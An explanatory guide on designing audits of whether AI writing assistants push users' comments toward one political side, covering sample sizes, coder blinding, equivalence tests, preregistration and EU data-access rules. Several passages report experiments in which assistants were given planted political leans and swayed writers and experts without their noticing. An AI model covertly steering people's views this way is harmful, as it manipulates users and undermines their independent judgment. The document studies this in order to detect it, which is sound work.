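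The most convincing before-and-after result would be a sudden shift in stance that begins when the assistant changes, appears only on topics where tests have shown it favors one side, and doesn't appear on a similar platform without it. A slow drift over two years would be much harder to attribute to the assistant.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | What an auditor can estimate | What remains uncertain |
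|---|---|---|
| Finished texts only | The approximate share of texts with substantial AI involvement, and changes in average stance | Whether the assistant caused those changes |
| Drafts and final versions | How far the stance moved between versions | How the writer would have revised alone, and whether the assistant had already influenced the draft |
| Full interaction logs | Which suggestions people saw, what they accepted or rejected, and what they typed next | Whether they would have made the same points anyway |
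| Random assignment | The assistant's average influence, including on self-typed words | Its influence on any particular writer, and on people or tasks outside the experiment |

Drafts are most useful when the assistant rewrites a complete text. The auditor can score the draft and the rewrite, then run the draft through the assistant again to see whether it usually shifts the stance in the same direction. With autocomplete, the assistant may influence the writer from the first sentence, so there may be no uninfluenced draft to compare.

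Logs can reveal influence that writers overlooked. Bhat and colleagues replayed participants' sessions to them, and one said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance". The logs also show that people with an assistant had suggestions on their screens for about 110 seconds on average. In a simulation using the control group's pauses, suggestions would have appeared for 72 seconds. People therefore seem to have spent at least 37 seconds reading and judging suggestions, including some that added no words to the essay.

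Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, so news events and people's choice of assistant can't explain a difference between them. An experiment still works best alongside other data. It can estimate how far an assistant shifts the average text's stance, logs can show which suggestions people accepted, and published texts can show roughly how common assisted writing has become outside the experiment.

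## How should an audit be designed so that its result holds up?

Suppose a newspaper plans to add an "improve my comment" button to its website and hires an auditor to test whether the assistant behind it pushes comments toward one political side. The auditor can recruit writers and randomly choose who gets the button, so the auditor knows which comments had help. The result can still mislead if the auditor picks lopsided issues or chooses the analysis after seeing the scores.

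### State the claim

The auditor should first write down the exact claim the audit will test. For the newspaper, it could be "When UK adults use this version of the assistant to improve a comment on a political issue, the comment they publish moves left or right by more than 2 points out of 100, compared with one they revise alone." This claim is about directional shift, so extremity shift would need a separate claim.

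The words "the comment they publish" matter because writers reject some rewrites. Röttger and colleagues left these cases, 15.7% of the total, out of their main analysis. If those writers had published their own text, the shift in perceived extremity across all cases would have been about 3.8 points instead of 4.5. The newspaper will publish everyone's comments, so its auditor should count a rejected rewrite as no change.

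The claim also depends on who the writers are. In the same experiment, writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with an assistant, while those at the 90th gained only 2.6. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean, but an auditor who recruits only fluent writers could still underestimate the button's effect on everyone else's comments.

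It is harder to decide how small a shift matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which people keep updating their opinions by mixing their initial view with what others post, after an assistant has pulled each post part of the way toward a fixed point. If everyone starts with the same opinion, the equations give

final opinion = (w × start + (1 − w) × p × fixed point) ÷ (1 − (1 − w) × (1 − p))

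Here *w* is the weight people give their initial view, and *p* is how far the assistant moves a post, as a fraction of the distance to the fixed point. If people start at 50, the fixed point is 70 and *p* is 0.1, the assistant moves the first posts by 2 points. Opinions then settle at 55.7 if *w* is 0.2, but at 51.8 if *w* is 0.5. The model assumes that every post goes through the assistant, which is unlikely on a newspaper's website. But it shows that a 2-point shift isn't automatically harmless, so the auditor should explain why they chose their limit.

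### Balance the issues

Röttger and colleagues built their balanced pool of 100 propositions from political issues that people raised in real conversations with AI models. The balance lets an auditor tell apart a political lean and a general tendency to make texts more favourable.

| What the assistant does | Change on left-wing propositions | Change on right-wing propositions | Average shift in favour | Average shift to the left |
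|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the left | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Makes every text more favourable | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |

An audit that uses only left-wing propositions can't distinguish an assistant that moves text to the left from one that moves text in favour of any proposition. Both could show the same change, such as +5, and look equally left-wing. The second kind is plausible, since one model in Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiment moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

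### Choose the comparison

The audited assistant's measured influence depends on what the auditor compares it with. In this invented example, higher scores are further left.

| Comparison group | Group's average score | Audited assistant's average score | Difference | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 | 56 | +6 | Would adding the button change the comments? |
| Neutral assistant | 52 | 56 | +4 | How much of the change comes from this assistant's lean? |
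| Rival product | 55 | 56 | +1 | Would buying the other product help? |

The newspaper is deciding whether to add the button at all, so it needs the first comparison. The third could be badly misleading on its own, because two products can lean the same way. A developer trying to fix the assistant would learn more from the second, or from testing the same model with and without one of its instructions, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok.

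#### Use the writer's own draft?

Comparing each assisted comment with the same writer's draft removes most of the variation between people. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 4.5-point shift takes 155 pairs, or 310 texts. Comparing separate groups of writers without drafts takes 968 texts, 484 in each group, if scores have a standard deviation of 25.

The disadvantage is that the first draft can anchor the second. Someone who has just written 100 words against a policy may feel committed to that position and resist suggestions they would otherwise have accepted. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the assistant's ideas would carry over into the unassisted text.

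People have to write a comment before the newspaper's button can improve it, so the draft is a natural part of that task. Requiring a draft would distort the task for autocomplete, so an auditor could instead ask writers to rate their position from 0 to 100 before they start, and adjust for that rating in the analysis. If the ratings correlate at 0.8 with the stance of the finished texts, the number of writers needed falls from 484 to about 175 per group. A rating might also anchor writers a little, but it gives them no wording to reuse.

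### Assign writers at random

In the newspaper's audit, every writer drafts comments on three propositions. The auditor then randomly assigns each writer to revise all their comments either alone, with the audited assistant, or with an assistant that has a planted lean. The group that revises alone is necessary because people may shift their stance when they reread a draft.

A trial of AI agents shows why random assignment is useful. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Separate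 coin flips determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for the option it was assigned, and participants didn't know about the coin flips.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. The researchers estimated the effect of the agent's lean by comparing how often participants chose option A when the agent favoured A and when it favoured B. If 86% follow the agent in both cases, those shares are 86% and 14%, and the gap of 72 percentage points matches the trial's estimate. For the final recommendation, the gap was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

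Without the coin flips, the 86% would have meant little, because the practitioners and the agent might have had the same preferences. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So an auditor can't make an assistant neutral just by not telling it to lean. An assistant that only corrects spelling, or always offers the best argument for each side, would be a better attempt at neutrality.

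The trial measured decisions, so it doesn't test whether a scorer can detect stance in someone's prose. The researchers also told the agent to argue for one side, so the 72-point figure isn't an estimate of what an ordinary assistant does.

In one study, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An auditor should therefore keep drafts and logs rather than rely on asking writers whether the assistant influenced them. These records should show what the assistant offered, what the writer accepted and changed, and which version of the assistant was running.

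### Test the scorer with known changes

Giving assistants known political leans tests whether the whole procedure can detect influence, even when writers edit some of it out. The auditor could instruct assistants to lean strongly left, mildly left, mildly right or strongly right, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with their graded political instructions. The scores should follow that order, with the group that revised alone falling between the mildly left and mildly right groups.

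Mild leans matter most because if the scorer detects only strong ones, a result of zero for the audited assistant doesn't rule out a mild lean. Detecting mild leans also takes more writers. With three comments per writer, an audit needs about 7 writers to detect a 15-point shift and about 59 to detect a 5-point shift.

Assistants deliberately given a bias for an audit can change writers' own views, and in the experiments on writers' attitudes, telling people about the bias afterwards didn't undo the shift. For a rewriting tool, the auditor can avoid much of this risk by running stored drafts through the biased assistants and scoring the output without showing it to the writers. This tests only the scorer, so it is still useful to test the full procedure on a small group of writers, with ethical review.

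An instruction to lean toward one side shifts the text in a known direction, but by an uncertain amount. It also can't be used to test whether the scorer adds points for polish. To test that, the auditor needs style-only pairs, in which an editor corrects and smooths a comment without changing its position. The edits should change spelling, length and fluency about as much as the audited assistant does. Separate readers then compare the two versions and mark any claim the editor added, dropped or qualified. The auditor keeps only the pairs with no such changes. Polish is less likely to sway these readers because they check specific claims rather than judge how strongly the text takes a side.

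Suppose the audited assistant shifts the stance scores of 155 comments by an average of 6 points (95% interval ± 3.1), and 155 pairs that differ only in style show an average shift of 4. Subtracting the style-only shift leaves 2 points. If scoring error accounts for half the variance of the assistant's changes and all the variance of the style-only ones, the 95% interval is now 2 ± 3.9. That interval includes zero, so the assistant's apparent influence could be entirely an effect of polish on the scores.

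### Score the comments

Coders should rate every draft and final version on the same scale, from 0 (firmly against the proposition) to 100 (firmly in favour), with a separate option for texts whose position is unclear to them. Half the coders for each text should come from the political left and half from the right. Coders shouldn't know who wrote the text, which version it is or that the study concerns AI.

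A coder who sees both versions of a comment will probably guess the purpose of the study. It is safer to give each coder equal numbers of drafts and final versions, all from different writers, and adjust for each coder's tendency to rate high or low. At the end, the auditor can ask coders which texts they think an AI helped write. If the measured influence comes mainly from coders who guess well, blinding has failed.

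With ten ratings per text, 217 pairs of texts need 4,340 ratings, or 434 coders who each read ten texts. Röttger and colleagues found that excluding people who rushed or gave the same answer throughout made little difference to their results, but the auditor should still decide in advance whom to exclude.

LLM coders can supply a second set of scores. The auditor should fix the models, versions and prompts before anyone scores the audit's comments, and should publish the results from all of them. The human panel remains the main scorer even if a model's scores give a clearer result.

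### How many writers?

The figure of 155 pairs assumes that each pair comes from a different writer. Three pairs from one person contain less information, because someone who accepts big changes to one comment may do so with all of them. The adjustment is

pairs needed = pairs from separate writers × (1 + (pairs per writer − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in the changes that comes from differences between writers. If it is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.4, so the auditor needs 217 pairs from 73 writers. That is 62 more pairs than if each writer contributed one comment, but the auditor has to recruit less than half as many writers.

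These numbers are enough to detect a change from draft to final version. Comparing that change with the change among people who revise alone takes more writers, because the second group's average is also uncertain. If changes in both groups have a standard deviation of 20, each group needs 145 writers. People revising alone probably make smaller changes. If the standard deviation in their group is only 10, each group needs 91 writers.

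#### Showing that there is little or no influence

A statistically insignificant result wouldn't be enough for the newspaper to announce that the assistant doesn't push comments either way. If 155 pairs show an average shift of 2 points, the 95% interval runs from about −1.1 to 5.1, which includes zero but also a shift larger than the one Röttger and colleagues found.

An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a shift of a chosen size in either direction. For a limit of 2 points, the usual 90% interval must lie entirely between −2 and +2. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing, if the true shift is zero, is

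pairs = ((1.645 + 1.28) × standard deviation ÷ limit)²

With a standard deviation of 20, this gives about 857 pairs if each comes from a separate writer, or 1,200 pairs from 400 writers if each writer contributes three.

| Aim | Pairs from separate writers | Pairs with three per writer | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 4.5-point change from the draft | 155 | 217 | 73 |
| Show that any change from the draft is under 2 points | 857 | 1,200 | 400 |

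#### More propositions or more writers?

Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of propositions. Suppose the assistant's true effect varies between propositions with a standard deviation of 6 points. Even with 400 writers, 20 propositions would leave a 90% interval of about ±2.5 points for the average effect on political issues in general, so the assistant could never pass the 2-point test. With 100 propositions, the interval would be about ±1.5 points, and the assistant could pass if the estimate were close to zero.

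A claim limited to the 20 propositions tested would not cover everything the newspaper's readers will comment on. The auditor can spread the same writers over more propositions with almost no extra effort.

### Fix the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. The plan should contain the claim, the limit for the equivalence test, the exclusions and the main analysis. It should also cover difficult cases, such as rewrites that reverse the writer's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues left these rewrites out of their main analysis, but in the newspaper's audit, a reversed comment that the writer publishes is the most serious kind of influence.

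Registering a plan late weakens the protection it gives. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs when 17 participants had already started, so readers have to trust that the early sessions didn't affect it. A change of plan is less of a problem if the researchers explain it. Röttger and colleagues had planned to analyse edited and unedited AI paragraphs separately, but compared human-written and assisted ones instead. They disclosed the change and reported that excluding the edits didn't alter the findings.

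The auditor should also commit to publishing results for each proposition and for left-wing and right-wing coders separately, although most of these results will be imprecise. If 217 pairs cover 20 propositions, each proposition has about 11 pairs and a 95% interval of around ±12 points. If the assistant has no influence, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If one proposition shows a striking result, the auditor should therefore run a new test of that proposition rather than present the result as a main finding.

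### Repeat the test after updates

An audit applies to the version that the auditor tested. For their main study in June and July 2025, Röttger and colleagues accessed ChatGPT's model through a service address ending in "latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version. Features can also disappear. LinkedIn withdrew its post-improvement tool shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted a paper that gives the tool as a prominent example of AI-mediated communication.

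Any change to the model or its hidden instructions is a reason to test again, since a single guideline shifted Grok's answers on abortion. For a rewriting tool, the auditor can run the stored drafts through the new version several times and have coders score the results. This takes little work, but it misses any change in how often writers accept or edit the rewrites. Testing autocomplete requires new writers, because each suggestion depends on what the person has just typed.

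Coders' standards may also change between rounds. The auditor should mix some texts from the first audit into the second and check whether those texts get the same scores.

### What can outside auditors obtain?

An outside auditor can do most of this with an ordinary account and paid participants. Companies hold the rest of the evidence, including records of how people use the assistant and sometimes the instructions it receives.

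The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It covers only services that the European Commission has formally designated as very large online platforms or search engines, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access under Article 40:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
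|---|---|---|
| Possible use in an audit | Published posts | Logs of suggestions and acceptances, if the company keeps them |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | As for public data, but they must also belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge |
| Who decides | The company, which has to provide the data without undue delay | A national regulator, normally within 80 working days |

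In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. These include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, so a study of political lean could plausibly qualify. Companies should publish catalogues of their non-public data, but researchers can also request unlisted data. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request, though commercial considerations alone don't justify an automatic refusal.

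Regulators have sometimes had to enforce researchers' access even to public data. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission found X had delayed reviews and blocked independent researchers. The decision confirms that platforms can't use contracts to ban scraping or refuse researchers because of where they work.

The newspaper's auditor would probably get nothing by this route, because a comment button on a newspaper's website isn't a designated service, and an auditor working for a client may not count as independent of commercial interests. The rules also don't cover assistants built into word processors or email programs, unless they belong to a designated service. An assistant inside X, such as the "Explain this post" feature, is much more open to outside scrutiny.

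On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations. But chatting with the model doesn't necessarily involve a web search, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the question is unsettled. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish an essay is therefore using the part of the service whose legal status is least clear. The University of Oxford also says that neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's AI Act directly addresses influence through AI editing.

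Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to data but doesn't let them run experiments on a company's users. If a company has run its own randomised tests of the feature, researchers should ask for the results, which would be more valuable than logs.

Some companies offer access voluntarily. Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data through its privacy-preserving analysis tool. That gives researchers more control than "independence by permission", in which they state the hypotheses and the company tests them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) warns that industry research often produces results in line with the industry's interests. Anthropic still controls the tool, so an audit report should say what the researchers could and couldn't inspect.

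### What to publish

The auditor should publish enough for someone else to repeat the scoring and the analysis. Comments and logs can identify people, so the auditor needs to ask for the writers' consent beforehand. Sensitive material can be shared with another research team under restrictions. If some evidence is missing, the audit can still be useful, but it supports a weaker claim.

| Evidence to publish | Claim to make if it is missing |
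|---|---|
| A plan registered before scoring began | "We found a pattern that needs a new test" |
| Random assignment and a suitable comparison group | "Assisted and unassisted comments differed", without saying that the assistant caused it |
| The assistant's version, settings and test dates | "A product with this name showed this shift when we tested it" |
| The full list of propositions, with results for each | "The average shifted on the issues we chose", without calling it a left-wing or right-wing lean |
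| Scores for style-only pairs | "Coders scored the assisted comments differently", without saying that the stance changed |
| Scores for planted leans of several strengths | If no shift appeared, "our method found nothing, but we don't know what it could have found" |
| Ratings from human coders on both political sides | "This model, or this group of readers, saw a shift" |
| An equivalence test with a limit set in advance | "We did not detect a shift", without saying that there is none |
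| How many writers rejected the assistant's version | "The comments that writers accepted had shifted", without an estimate for all comments |
| Drafts, final texts, logs and individual scores | "The auditor reports a shift that nobody else has been able to check" |
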